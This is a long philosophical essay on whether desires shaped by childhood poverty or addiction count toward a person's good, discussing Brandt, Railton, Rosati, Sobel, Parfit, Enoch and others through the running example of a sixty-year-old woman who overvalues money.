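Some desires that persist despite knowledge of the facts seem clearly irrational. Sennett describes a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends. If no facts would weaken their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational.

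According to Sennett, anyone who suspects that these people have not really taken in the facts is either speculating or assuming what Brandt has to prove. If our only evidence that the alcoholic fails to appreciate the facts is that he still wants to drink, we have assumed that appreciating them would cure him. Noah Lemos, whom Sennett quotes, says that cognitive psychotherapy might remove some intense cravings, but that we have no reason to think it would remove all of them. Lemos also doubts that being free of such cravings is important to acting rationally.

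Brandt could say that his theory is meant for people whose minds work normally, but as Sennett points out, many otherwise ordinary people have a habit or obsession that facts do little to change. The woman with the savings could easily be one of them.

A better reply is that the alcoholic can have good reason not to drink even if his desire for a drink is rational in Brandt's sense, because he also wants his family and his job. Suppose he wants a drink at strength 9, his family at 7 and his job at 4, and all three desires would survive the test. If he would lose both his family and his job by drinking, he would lose 11 to gain 9. The same reasoning could show that the woman should stop working every weekend. But it would fail if the alcoholic wanted the drink at strength 12. It also counts his craving at full strength, and many people would say that satisfying the craving does him little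 or no good.

Sennett suggests using three categories instead of two. A desire would be irrational if the facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. The alcoholic's craving would then be non-rational, which sounds more accurate than calling it rational.

However, this doesn't show whether satisfying the craving is good for him. Brandt can't exclude every non-rational desire from a person's good, because many harmless tastes would also be non-rational. Fehige and Wessels use the example of preferring strawberries to blueberries, which reason neither requires nor forbids. They count this preference as rational because it is compatible with rationality. If Brandt counts the preference for strawberries because no fact would change it, he needs another reason not to count the craving for drink.

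### Facts that make no difference

Piper traces the problem with these cravings to Brandt's definition of relevance. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, she imagines wanting to drink herself into oblivion and remaining unmoved by medical articles about what alcohol does to the liver. If the articles don't affect her desire, Brandt has to regard them as irrelevant, so he can't criticise her for failing to take them seriously. Piper also finds the definition circular, because information is relevant if it affects desires, and it affects desires if it is relevant.

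The circularity is probably harmless. Brandt could drop the word "relevant" and ask people to consider all the available facts, since those that have no effect would not change the result. Piper's drinker may also have done less than the test requires, because she has read the articles but has not repeatedly pictured her own liver failing. If picturing it would weaken her desire, the information in the articles was relevant. Brandt has no further criticism of her desire only if picturing it would not weaken it, and Piper is right that he would then be unable to criticise some very destructive desires.

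Piper describes another way to understand Brandt's test, by analogy with Mill's claim that the best judges of two kinds of pleasure are people who have experienced both. On a "democratic" reading, the pleasure these judges choose is better because they choose it. On an "elite" reading, their experience lets them recognise which pleasure is already better. Piper reads Brandt's test democratically, so a desire is rational because it survives. On the elite reading, a desire would survive because the informed person recognised that it was rational.

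The elite reading would let us say that the alcoholic had failed to recognise something, and that the woman who was poor from birth overvalues money even though no fact would change her mind. But we would then need to know what makes a desire rational apart from whether it survives the test, and Brandt designed the test to avoid that question. Anyone who adopts this reading will have to argue directly about how much wealth is worth wanting.

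### Christmas carols and affection for one's mother

The test may also count too many desires as irrational. Almost every learned desire began with some association, and a person could remind herself that what she now wants differs from what first made it attractive. Brandt saw this problem. In a passage quoted in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he lists a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness as attachments that might turn out to be irrational. A baby may first become attached to his mother because she feeds him, but nobody thinks he should love her less once he is grown and can feed himself.

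This is why Brandt said that a desire is irrational only to the extent that thinking about the facts would actually diminish it. The man might conceivably love his mother less if he reminded himself every day that she no longer feeds him. If he would in fact go on loving her just as much, his affection is rational.

Piper replies that this distinction brings Brandt no closer to what is actual, because a claim about what would happen to a desire under certain conditions is already about an imagined situation. She thinks he could have got closer by counting a desire as irrational only if repeated reflection will in fact diminish it. But then he would have had to wait for the results before judging any desire, and he wants to say in advance that benevolence is rational.

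Piper's objection overlooks the difference between what could conceivably happen in an imagined case and what would happen. We can conceive of a teacup breaking when it falls onto a thick carpet, but most teacups would not break, and we can get evidence for this by dropping a few. Brandt can make the same distinction about desires, but he lacks the evidence. Nobody has asked a large number of people to picture the relevant facts for several months and then measured how much they still loved money, carols or their mothers.

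This makes it risky to use the carols to defend the woman's desire, or to use the theory of extinction to attack it. If her love of money is like the man's love for his mother, it no longer depends on the relief that first produced it. Shope compares such desires to a belief that someone forms out of prejudice and later finds good evidence for, and complains that Brandt overlooks this possibility. Brandt could reply that a desire that began badly but later gained good support should survive his test, which is the result Shope would want. But a desire might also survive without that support, merely because it had become a habit.

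### Stronger methods

According to Sennett, Daniels complains that Brandt does not allow expert psychotherapy, drugs, or changes to behaviour through reward and punishment. Daniels suggests that we might use more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires that survive the test.

It is hard to know which desires are clearly mistaken before using the techniques. A drug that made the woman indifferent to money might also make her indifferent to her niece, and we would not conclude that her affection was a mistake. If we gave her the drug only because we had already decided that she wanted money too much, its effect could not support that decision.

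Brandt would have more reason to accept help from a therapist than to accept a drug, because a therapist could make the woman more aware of the facts. The therapist might help her remember the coin meter in detail, or notice that she feels anxious whenever she spends money. Brandt worries that a therapist's prestige or praise might change her desires, but a careful therapist could limit that influence.

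Sennett doubts that we can separate facts from other influences as neatly as Brandt hopes. Some of the treatments Brandt relies on as evidence combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, and they may work only because of the combination. If the woman could look calmly at her bank statement only after a breathing exercise, Brandt's test would exclude the exercise, even though it might be what enables her to take in the figures. Sennett adds that Brandt keeps some conditions that have little to do with information, such as picturing the facts vividly and repeatedly, which a person does not need to do to correct a belief about the date of a train.

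Even if the desire changes, the truth of the facts may not be the cause. Sennett points out that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can also change desires. Someone who believes in conditioning could say that desires respond to it and have little to do with facts. The woman might likewise want money less because she was tired of thinking about it every day.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Psychologists could ask one group of people who love money to picture true facts about their finances, and another group to picture equally detailed falsehoods that they believed. If the desire for money weakened equally in both groups, the effect would not depend on truth. Brandt could still say that the first group's desires had changed in response to the truth, but he would have trouble explaining why this made the original desires mistaken, when a convincing falsehood would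 have changed them just as much.

Brandt maintained that the psychological generalisations he relied on were sound, and that even if they needed changes, it would still be useful to show how a psychological theory could support conclusions about what is good. Sennett agrees that this would be useful. But Daniels suspects that the theory of learning behind the test is only a fragment of an adequate one, and a verdict on the woman's desire can be no more reliable than the theory used to predict how she would respond.

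### Can "good" mean "rationally desired"?

Suppose the woman completes the test and still wants wealth at strength 6. Brandt would say that she rationally desires more wealth, and he proposes that we say this instead of "more wealth is good."

Brandt proposes to replace the ordinary word "good" with talk of rational desire, not to report what people mean by it. According to Sennett, Brandt claims that philosophers can use this replacement to make every identifiable point they have used "good" to make, and to raise questions about desires that the ordinary word is not flexible enough to raise. So a critic can't refute Brandt by pointing out that a dictionary defines "good" differently, and has to find something worth saying that can't be said in terms of rational desire.

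Sennett points to the way we use "good" to guide action, citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that moral language has "prescriptive meaning" beyond what it describes. If a friend tells a woman who wants more wealth that it would not be good for her, he is advising her not to pursue it. If he tells her that her desire would fade after twenty sessions of vivid thought, he is making a prediction, and she can ask why it should matter to her. Brandt could answer that she would be giving up a desire that depends on her not thinking clearly. Many people would consider that a good reason, but they do so because they already value clear thinking.

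Piper also finds values in the test, which Brandt describes as "value-free reflection", because it favours thought over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. She does not object to his translating "good" into these terms, since she thinks any rational discussion depends on such values. She objects instead that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Even on her reading, the result could matter to the woman, who would have some reason to distrust a desire she could keep only by avoiding certain thoughts.

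A person's good may also include things that no fact would make her want. In another paper summarised by Fehige and Wessels, Velleman starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can" and concludes that something is good for a person only if she can care about it. This is much weaker than requiring that she would want it after reflection. The woman might come to care about free weekends if she spent a few with friends, even if thinking about them would never make her want one. The weekends could then be good for her under Velleman's condition, but not under Brandt's definition, which requires that thinking about the facts would be enough to give her the desire.

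## Whose informed desires should set the standard?

If no fact would weaken the woman's love of money, Brandt has no objection to it. Other philosophers have looked for a better standard. She might defer to a version of herself who knew everything, or to the person she would have been if her family had not been poor. Or she might ask whether wealth is worth wanting as much as she wants it, regardless of what anyone would want.

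### A fully informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks us to imagine giving a person unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of her body, mind, circumstances and history. We then ask this idealised person what she would want her actual self to want if she were in her actual self's position. On his account, whatever would satisfy those recommended wants is good for her actual self.

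Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this, and would also know how little the actual Lonnie will enjoy clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. He might therefore want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

crazy88, who co-wrote a post on these theories for the online forum LessWrong, uses the example of a film to explain why philosophers turned to asking what a fully informed version of a person would advise him to do, rather than what that version would want for himself. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of him would already know them and have no wish to look. The difference also matters for money. A woman who knew the date of her death and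 every bill she would ever receive would have no use for a reserve. Her actual self knows neither, so an adviser who imagined being in her position might well want her to keep one.

Murphy (1999) notes that, of Railton, Brandt and Henry Sidgwick, only Railton asks about desires concerning other desires. This helps with the drinker whose craving persists even after he learns every fact. Brandt has to call that craving rational, but for Railton, the drinker's adviser could feel the same craving and still want his actual self to be free of it. Railton accepts that someone may keep a desire after finding that full reflection does not support it, but he expects her to count that finding against acting on the desire.

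The woman might likewise picture the facts for months, still want wealth at strength 6, and yet wish she cared more about a free weekend, which she wants at strength 4. Her desire for wealth would then be fully rational by Brandt's definition, but the weekend could still be better for her than the money by Railton's.

The adviser would also know whether, and how far, poverty made the woman love money, which the woman herself can only suspect. This knowledge need not lead the adviser to discourage that love. Railton includes a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the relevant facts. If the adviser saw that saving had given the woman's life structure for fifty years, and that at sixty she would find nothing to replace it, the adviser might want her to go on loving money.

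The adviser is the woman herself with more knowledge, so her preferences start from the woman's own desires. Someone who was poor from birth, and whose love of money no fact would weaken, would presumably have an adviser who also loved money and saw nothing wrong with it. Railton's account therefore improves on Brandt's only when the person would, on reflection, have reservations about her desire. Railton accepts results of this kind. He says that some people may be put together in such a way that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing. If we find someone's desires philistine, he would rather we say that what they desire lacks aesthetic value than that it could never be part of anyone's good.

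Another difficulty is that wanting something can be good for a person even if getting it isn't, and vice versa. A man with insomnia may fall asleep sooner if he stops wanting to so badly, so his adviser would want him not to want sleep, even though sleep would be good for him. Railton can partly deal with this case because he also lets the adviser say what the person should seek, or how he should act to get it. But the woman's adviser might want her to pursue wealth only because having a goal keeps her cheerful. That would show that pursuing wealth was good for her, but not whether having it was.

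Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how we could tell what an adviser would recommend for its own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. Would a fully informed David want him to go just for the music? Lonnie's case is easier, since he wants to be well and clear liquids are a means to that.

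Zhuang thinks Railton has no satisfactory answer. If we can't tell without first knowing that music is good for David, the explanation seems circular. If we infer the answer from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we infer it from what an informed David would come to love, a David with no feeling for music has no evident reason to go.

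The charge of circularity seems too strong, because there could be a definite fact about what the adviser would want even if we could not discover it. But the other two difficulties apply to the woman. If we infer her good from her present love of money, her inflated desire counts in full. If we infer it from what she would love if she had complete knowledge, she can ask why that should matter to her now.

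### Knowing more and being less like her

Loeb (1995) observes that full-information theories have survived much clever criticism, partly because they are intuitively very appealing. His own challenge, which MIT OpenCourseWare sets out, is that they rely both on the idea that a person's good depends substantially on what she desires and on the conflicting idea that it depends substantially on how well informed she is. Loeb argues that a full-information theory can do justice to either idea, but not to both.

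Suppose we improve the woman's knowledge gradually. At first she just reads her pension statement carefully, and nobody would doubt that the resulting desires are hers. Then she pictures the facts every day for a year. Later she learns more economics than anyone alive, and finally she knows from the inside what it would be like to be a nun, a shipping heiress or a concert violinist. At each stage she knows more about what wealth can and cannot do. But if the best-informed version of her wants her actual self to give the savings away and take up the violin, her actual self may not see what this has to do with her.

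We could avoid this by stopping early, as Brandt does, but a truth about wealth that is too complicated for a sixty-year-old to understand could still affect how well her life goes.

Rosati raises the same worry about such theories, which she calls "Ideal Advisor" views. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how they feel, but if she has no empathy herself, she may be unmoved by what this kinder adviser wants. In the same way, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Similarly, an adviser who understood the pleasures of idleness might recommend free weekends to a woman who has never been able to sit still.

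Norlin replies that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question. Many probably would, at least in cases like Lonnie's. But people who did not care would be a problem for the theory, and the woman may be one of them.

Railton replies more directly that facts about the actual person, not the adviser's wants, make something good for her. He compares the adviser to an ideally informed physicist who puts the chance of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one in five. The physicist bases this figure on physical facts that do not depend on his estimate. Clear liquids are likewise good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his constitution and his tastes, and his adviser only reports what those facts support.

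This makes the adviser seem less like a stranger giving orders. But it works best where we already agree which facts matter, as we do about dehydration. The facts about the woman include her love of money, her comfortable pension and her ability to enjoy a weekend off. We have to ask the adviser how much each of these matters, and her answer will depend on what she cares about. So Loeb's challenge still applies, because the woman can ask why the adviser's concerns should govern her life.

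### Can one person judge many different lives?

Rosati (1995) doubts that an adviser could take in and compare all the lives open to the woman, as we have assumed so far. Appreciating some lives requires a particular character, whereas on the theories she criticises, full information replaces people's particular outlooks with an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective".

As Norlin explains her argument, a person can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one of them doesn't change her tastes. But in choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, she would be deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change like a chameleon, and might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. The woman's adviser would similarly have to feel the loss of every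 pound as a careful saver does, and also feel the indifference of someone who spends without noticing.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises related objections, which crazy88 summarises. Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, lose her memory after each one, and regain all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that the process might drive the adviser mad, and that she still might not judge the lives well, because suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it.

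In the woman's case, the final stage might produce the very desire we are trying to assess. Her adviser would remember the cold flat, along with many other lives that began in poverty. If early shortage inflates a desire for wealth, the adviser, who would remember more shortage than anyone has ever lived through, might love money more than the woman does. If the memories had no such effect, we could ask whether the adviser really knew what those childhoods were like.

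In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post crazy88 co-wrote, one reader imagines himself as a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a wonderful idea, and denies that he should adopt the addict's opinion just because the addict has tried it. Living a life can distort a person's judgement of it as well as inform it. A critic will say that poverty distorted the woman's judgement as heroin distorts an addict's, while she may say that it taught her what money is worth. We can't consult the adviser until we have decided how much weight she should give to her own memories of being poor.

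Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisers. A fully informed version of the eight-year-old with the coin meter might recommend wealth, while a fully informed version of the sixty-year-old might recommend free weekends. Picking one adviser seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh it. A contributor to *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's argument, suggests that if equally well-informed advisers disagree about two lives, we should conclude that the lives are incomparable. That is reasonable for the lives of a nun and a violinist, but it would be disappointing if we couldn't compare a thousand pounds with a free weekend either.

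Railton sees no harm if an adviser finds several sets of wants equally good. He is more concerned that there might be no definite fact about what the adviser would want. He suggests that we could build up the adviser's desires through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect. But he admits that this assumes the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". The assumption is especially doubtful for the woman, whose desires might depend on whether she pictured the rescue or the climb first.

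Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser who had known far better lives might think her actual self so limited as to be better off dead. An adviser who remembered being a billionaire might likewise see no point in another thousand pounds. She would be judging the money against what she was used to, when we want to know what it would do for the woman. The comment about heroin also includes a possible solution. The adviser could be made to understand accurately how the actual person would experience each improvement, without measuring it as a gain or loss from her own position. If that is possible, a more careful description of the adviser can meet this objection.

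Norlin says that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an Ideal Advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require complete knowledge, and that she might accept a theory that required only what a person is capable of knowing. The woman could rely on an advisor with this more limited knowledge when deciding about a weekend, because she has had free weekends and has been paid for extra shifts. But if she is deciding whether to be a person who loves money at all, she is comparing whole ways of life, and the doubts about the advisor are harder to avoid.

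Some philosophers would set the standard without informed selves. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a theory based on people's actual desires, arguing that supposedly defective desires either aren't defective or cause no difficulty for it. On that theory, the woman's desire counts at strength 6, whatever an informed version of her would want.

### The self with a comfortable childhood

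If the objection to the woman's desire is that poverty distorted it, a more obvious standard is what she would have wanted without the poverty. In the illustration, her comfortable self wants wealth at strength 2, so we would count the desire at 2. This standard would also cover the person who was poor from birth, because even if no facts could weaken her desire, we could still ask how strong it would have been after a different childhood.

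But a comfortable childhood shapes people's desires too, and the result depends on which one we imagine. The figures are again only for illustration:

| Childhood she might have had | Resulting strength of her desire for wealth | Excess in her actual desire of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with plenty of money who never mentioned it | 1 | 5 |
| Her own parents, with a steady wage | 2 | 4 |
| Well-paid parents who praised her for saving | 5 | 1 |
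| A rich family used to luxury | 9 | −3 |

If we took the rich family as the standard, we would have to say she wants wealth too little. This is not far-fetched, because in the survey by Hoyer and colleagues, American adults who remembered richer childhoods tended to be greedier.

The natural reply is to change as little as possible, keeping her parents, her temperament and her street but giving her father a steady wage. Her desire would then have a strength of 2. This is a sensible way to find out how much poverty added to her desire, but to treat 2 as the right strength, we also need some reason to think that her comfortable self is a better judge of what money is worth.

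Whether poverty distorts desires is the point in dispute, so we can't make the comfortable self the standard just because she escaped poverty. Nor can we say that she knows more, since she has never watched a meter run out or had to choose between food and heating. She may assume that money will always turn up, save nothing, and be in serious trouble if she loses her job at fifty. Someone who has never been short of money may value it too little, just as someone who has always been short may value it too much, because each has seen only part of what money can do.

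If the comfortable self learned about poverty as vividly as someone who had lived through it, she might come to want wealth as much as the woman does. With a less vivid understanding, she would still be missing something. Sobel's claim that people must live some lives to judge them makes this problem worse, because the comfortable self would have to be poor to be fully informed.

The standard also seems to work in both directions. If the woman should defer to the person she would have been without poverty, that comfortable self might equally defer to the person she would have been with it. The woman would then count her desire for wealth at 2 and her comfortable self would count hers at 6, so the two would simply swap attitudes. To prevent this, we need a reason to think that living in comfort informs a person's desires better than living in poverty does.

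Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a similar instability. Someone considering marriage knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Her preferences can't provide a stable standard of her well-being, because they change with the life she leads. Zhuang reports that Bykvist has also argued that how a person would have felt about a life, had she never led it, is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. If Bykvist is right, the comfortable self's indifference to a larger balance is irrelevant to how good the balance is for the woman who earned it, because the comfortable self never led that woman's life.

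This conclusion may be too strong. A friend who has never led the woman's life can sometimes see more clearly than the woman herself that she is overworking. But we trust such a friend because she notices something true about the woman, such as how tired she is. A comfortable childhood alone would not give the friend authority.

Finally, poverty probably shaped many of the woman's other desires. It may have made her fond of the neighbour who lent her mother coins, or anxious that no child on her street should be cold. If we replace all her desires with those she would have had growing up in comfort, we lose these attachments. If we replace only her desire for wealth, we have already assumed that poverty distorted that desire and not the others.

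### Is wealth worth wanting so much?

All the standards so far depend on what someone wants, or would want in other circumstances. Parfit rejects them in *Rationality and Reasons* as accounts of what people have reason to want and do. On what he calls desire-based theories, a person has a reason to do something if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires, or if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. On the value-based theory that Parfit accepts, her reasons come from facts that make the thing worth achieving. On this view, even if learning every fact would cause her to want something, it would not follow that she had a reason to want it.

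The two kinds of theory usually agree about whether to fulfil a desire, because most of what people want is in some way worth achieving, but they are more likely to disagree about how strong the reason is. On most desire-based theories, a stronger desire gives a stronger reason, so the woman has more reason to earn another thousand pounds than to take the weekend off. Parfit thinks we have to compare what the money and the weekend are worth, so if poverty made her want money more without making it more worth having, it gave her no additional reason to pursue it.

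Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires, which he says desire-based theories cannot explain. This part of his view helps most with the woman's case. If a friend asked her what makes more wealth worth wanting for its own sake, she would not answer the question by saying that she would still want it after twenty sessions of vivid thought.

She might answer that wealth is the power to do things, which is worth having even if she never uses it. This answer is respectable and in the spirit of Nussbaum's list of capabilities, but it is a much better reason to want the first hundred thousand pounds than the next thousand. She can already afford nearly everything she might choose to do, so a little more money hardly increases her power. On this view she probably has some reason to want more wealth, but not enough to justify wanting it more than a weekend with her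 friends.

Her desire can still matter indirectly. Parfit points out that when someone has a desire, fulfilling it may give them pleasure, and leaving it unfulfilled may distress or distract them. These effects, rather than the desire itself, provide the reasons to fulfil it. If the woman would feel nothing when her balance rose, and would not mind if it stayed the same, the strength of her desire would add no reason to fulfil it.

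Criticising a desire for wealth requires no baseline. The man who grew up rich and wants wealth at strength 9 is open to the same criticism as the woman, and the comfortable self who saves nothing may have reason to care more about money. We can also criticise the love of money in someone poor from birth, even if neither she nor any adviser of hers would agree.

Parfit's theory concerns reasons, so we need a further step to reach a conclusion about the woman's good. We could say, for example, that something is good for her if she has reason to want it for her own sake. Anyone who takes this step gives up the idea that made desire theories attractive, which *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes as the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. If value doesn't depend on desire, those goals could be completely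 alien to hers.

Material on MIT OpenCourseWare raises the same problem for theories like Nussbaum's, which is whether a person's life would go better if she got supposedly good things that she didn't want. Suppose the woman's employer cancels her weekend shifts, and she spends the free days wandering around the house, wishing she were at work. She would have good grounds to deny that her life has improved, even if free weekends are worth having.

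One could require both conditions, so that something is good for her only if it is worth wanting and she wants it. More wealth would then do her little good, because it is worth little to her, and free weekends would do her none until she came to want them. Under Velleman's weaker condition, the weekends might be good for her sooner. Either way, her desires would still help determine what is good for her, but strengthening a desire would not by itself make its object better for her.

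Parfit's view also has a methodological disadvantage. Brandt and Railton want to explain value in terms of psychology, so that in principle we could learn about a person's good by studying how she would respond to facts. Parfit thinks we cannot explain what a reason is in other terms. The woman and her friend might agree about her pension, her childhood and everything she would want after any amount of reflection, and still disagree about whether another thousand pounds was worth a weekend. Parfit would say that at least one of them was mistaken, but we could not find out which by studying her desires further.

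## Does a bad origin discredit a desire?

Parfit's criticism of the woman's love of money would apply just as well to someone who had never been poor. Yet many people feel that her poverty is part of what is wrong. If she wants wealth so strongly only because her home was cold when she was eight, why should that strength bear on what is good for her now? One can turn this thought into an argument:

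1. Early deprivation caused the extra strength of her desire for wealth.
2. The process by which it did so did not respond to what wealth is worth.
3. Strength that comes from such a process adds nothing to a person's good.
4. So we should discount the extra strength when judging her good.

In the example, the critic would count her desire at 2 instead of 6. Research has not established premise 1, but we can assume it here, because without it there is no extra strength to discuss.

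People criticise beliefs in a similar way. Imagine a boy who believes there are 43 sheep in a field because he drew that number from a hat. He may be right, but the hat had no connection with the sheep, so once he remembers where he got the number, he has no reason to rely on it. The critic wants to make a similar objection to the strength of the woman's desire. The comparison is imperfect because the boy's belief should match the number of sheep, and it is less obvious what a desire should match.

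### Can poverty teach someone what money is worth?

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch explains what it means for a preference to respond to the worth of its object. He imagines a teenager who wants above all to be a composer but comes to prefer philosophy. She might change her mind on learning that philosophers find it easier to make a living, which is a fact about the two careers. But if she changes it because she could never be a great composer and it hurts to keep wanting to be one, she is responding to a fact about her desire. Enoch thinks the pain of wanting something is usually the wrong kind of reason to stop preferring it. Similarly, an offer of money for wanting a saucer of mud might give someone a reason to have the desire, but it would not make the mud worth having. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute this distinction.

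Whether premise 2 is true depends on how scarcity strengthened the woman's desire. If saving was a substitute for affection, or if shortage made her want money more without enjoying it more, the premise is true. But if she grew fond of coins because they kept heating the flat, she was responding to something true about coins.

Poverty can also make a child pay attention to money. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting, and games that once seemed dull come to seem a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that consent based on this new preference, such as agreeing to have another child, can be fully effective despite the unjust pressure, because the preference came from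 paying attention to parenting itself.

A girl who grows up poor attends to money more closely than most rich children do. She may notice that a neighbour with savings could leave a bad job when her father could not, or hear her mother's voice change when asking for a loan. If wealth is worth having partly because it frees people from having to ask for help, the girl is well placed to know this.

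But there are gaps in what she could learn. Pettigrew trusts attention because it leaves people room to make up their own minds, and he adds that they also need resources to do so, such as access to other ways of thinking. The girl could learn from poverty what it is like to have no money, but she had so little experience of holidays or free afternoons that she could hardly learn what money is worth compared with a weekend off.

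A more serious difficulty arises once she is secure. If a desire responds to what something is worth, it should weaken when the thing becomes worth less. Her desire may have done this when she was eight, if she cared less about coins on days when the meter was full. At sixty, another thousand pounds will hardly make her any more independent, yet she still wants more wealth at strength 6, so her desire is not responding to what more wealth is worth to her now.

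The critic would therefore do better to claim that whatever keeps the desire strong today does not respond to what more wealth is worth to her now. If she inherited a fortune and went on wanting more just as keenly, that would be evidence for the claim. This version of premise 2 is more plausible than the original, but it has nothing to do with poverty. A businesswoman whose love of money dates from her first big sale, and has not changed since, is open to the same criticism.

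Some desire theorists will reject premise 2 in either form. They hold that more wealth is good for the woman because she wants it, so there is no separate worth for her desire to respond to. Enoch replies in a footnote that even if some preferences determine what is desirable, those that derive from other preferences may not. That doesn't help here, because the woman wants wealth for its own sake. He also replies that his account is plausible enough to give us a reason to doubt that preferences determine what is desirable at all. If so, a critic who relies on premise 2 is arguing against the desire theory, and can't present the argument as a small correction to it.

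### Most desires have accidental causes

A man may love brass bands because his uncle played the cornet, and a woman may care about a football club because she grew up two streets from its ground. Neither compared the merits of the alternatives. If premise 3 is true, the strength of these attachments adds nothing to either person's good. Enoch points out that causes we are unaware of help shape many, perhaps all, of our preferences. He sees nothing suspicious in this as long as the preferences are not irrational.

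Hubin goes further and says that we can examine the causes, content and consequences of an intrinsic desire, but not the reasons for it, because there are none. He thinks this is as true of the desire to avoid pain as of the strangest craving. If he is right, no intrinsic desire responds to reasons, and anyone who accepts premise 3 may have to discount all intrinsic desires.

Premise 3 may not support the discount the critic wanted. In the illustration, 2 of the 6 came from the ordinary association that Mill described. Suppose poverty added the other 4 by the same kind of association, except that money brought greater relief. Then either both parts of her desire came from a process that responded to what money is worth, or neither did. The critic can discount all 6 or none, but has no reason to subtract exactly 4.

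In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and still loves to play. Breakey argues that stopping her would be a real harm, whatever her parents did. This is a good counterexample to premise 3 as it stands. However, tennis also benefits Amy in ways other than satisfying her desire to play, including the exercise and her enjoyment of her own skill. A critic can accept Breakey's view of Amy's case and still think that origins matter when someone wants a thing that would otherwise do her little good.

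Hubin's example of a desire like that is Scarlet, who wants to have a saucer of mud with her always, for no further reason. Most of us would find this baffling, but Hubin says that we fail to understand Scarlet, not her desire, and that she still has a reason to keep the saucer with her. Anything odd or irrational here reflects on her as a person and does not make it irrational for her to act on the desire. Similarly, a neighbour who can't see why the woman wants even more money may have learned something about her character, but has not shown that she has no reason to take an extra shift.

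Hubin's view doesn't rule out discounting the desire. He denies that irrationality can stop an intrinsic desire from giving someone a reason, but in a note he leaves open whether it could weaken that reason, and a critic may want only to reduce the desire's weight. He is also writing about reasons for action, while premise 3 is about a person's good. Still, he raises a problem even for partial discounts, which is that whatever someone wants, it is easy to invent a standard by which she ought to want something else. A critic who applies such a standard to the woman has to show that she would be irrational to reject it.

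### Would she accept how she came by it?

A critic could avoid discounting nearly every desire by restricting premise 3 to desires that are not really the person's own. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test for this in 1991. As Enoch describes it, the test is whether the person would have endorsed her preferences if she had reflected on the history that caused them.

The man who loves brass bands would pass easily, but the woman might not. When she thinks about the coin meter, she might be glad that she learned from it to be careful, or dismayed to realise that she still works on Saturdays because of a cold flat. If the question is whether the desire is her own, it seems right that the answer should depend on which attitude she would take.

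But a person can condemn how a desire began and still be glad to have it. Amy might say that no child should go through what she did, and that she would hate to give up tennis. Breakey quotes a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner that fits her case better. Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. They need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as they could have "autonomously retained" it. Bruckner uses this test to defend many adaptive preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. The test would also count the woman's love of money as rational, if she would endorse it after thinking about where it came from.

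Both tests depend on the person's own attitudes, which may have the same origin as the desire. Enoch describes a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this and feels no inner conflict about it. Enoch thinks her wholehearted acceptance makes her less autonomous. Poverty could have a milder effect of the same kind. A girl who learned that only people with money deserve respect may grow up to approve of her love of money because of that belief.

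Suppose instead that the woman disowns her desire and wishes she could spend a Saturday in the garden without thinking of the wages she was losing. Her not wanting the desire is some reason to give it less weight, but it would be just as good a reason if she had learned her love of money from a rich uncle rather than from early deprivation.

### Desires that injustice produced

Enoch proposes a different restriction. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. His main example is the hungry wife. He thinks she lets her oppressors shape her life when she acts on her preference. The fox who gave up on the grapes is different, because nobody wronged him. If Aesop had taken away grapes the fox was entitled to, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his indifference would not have been autonomous either.

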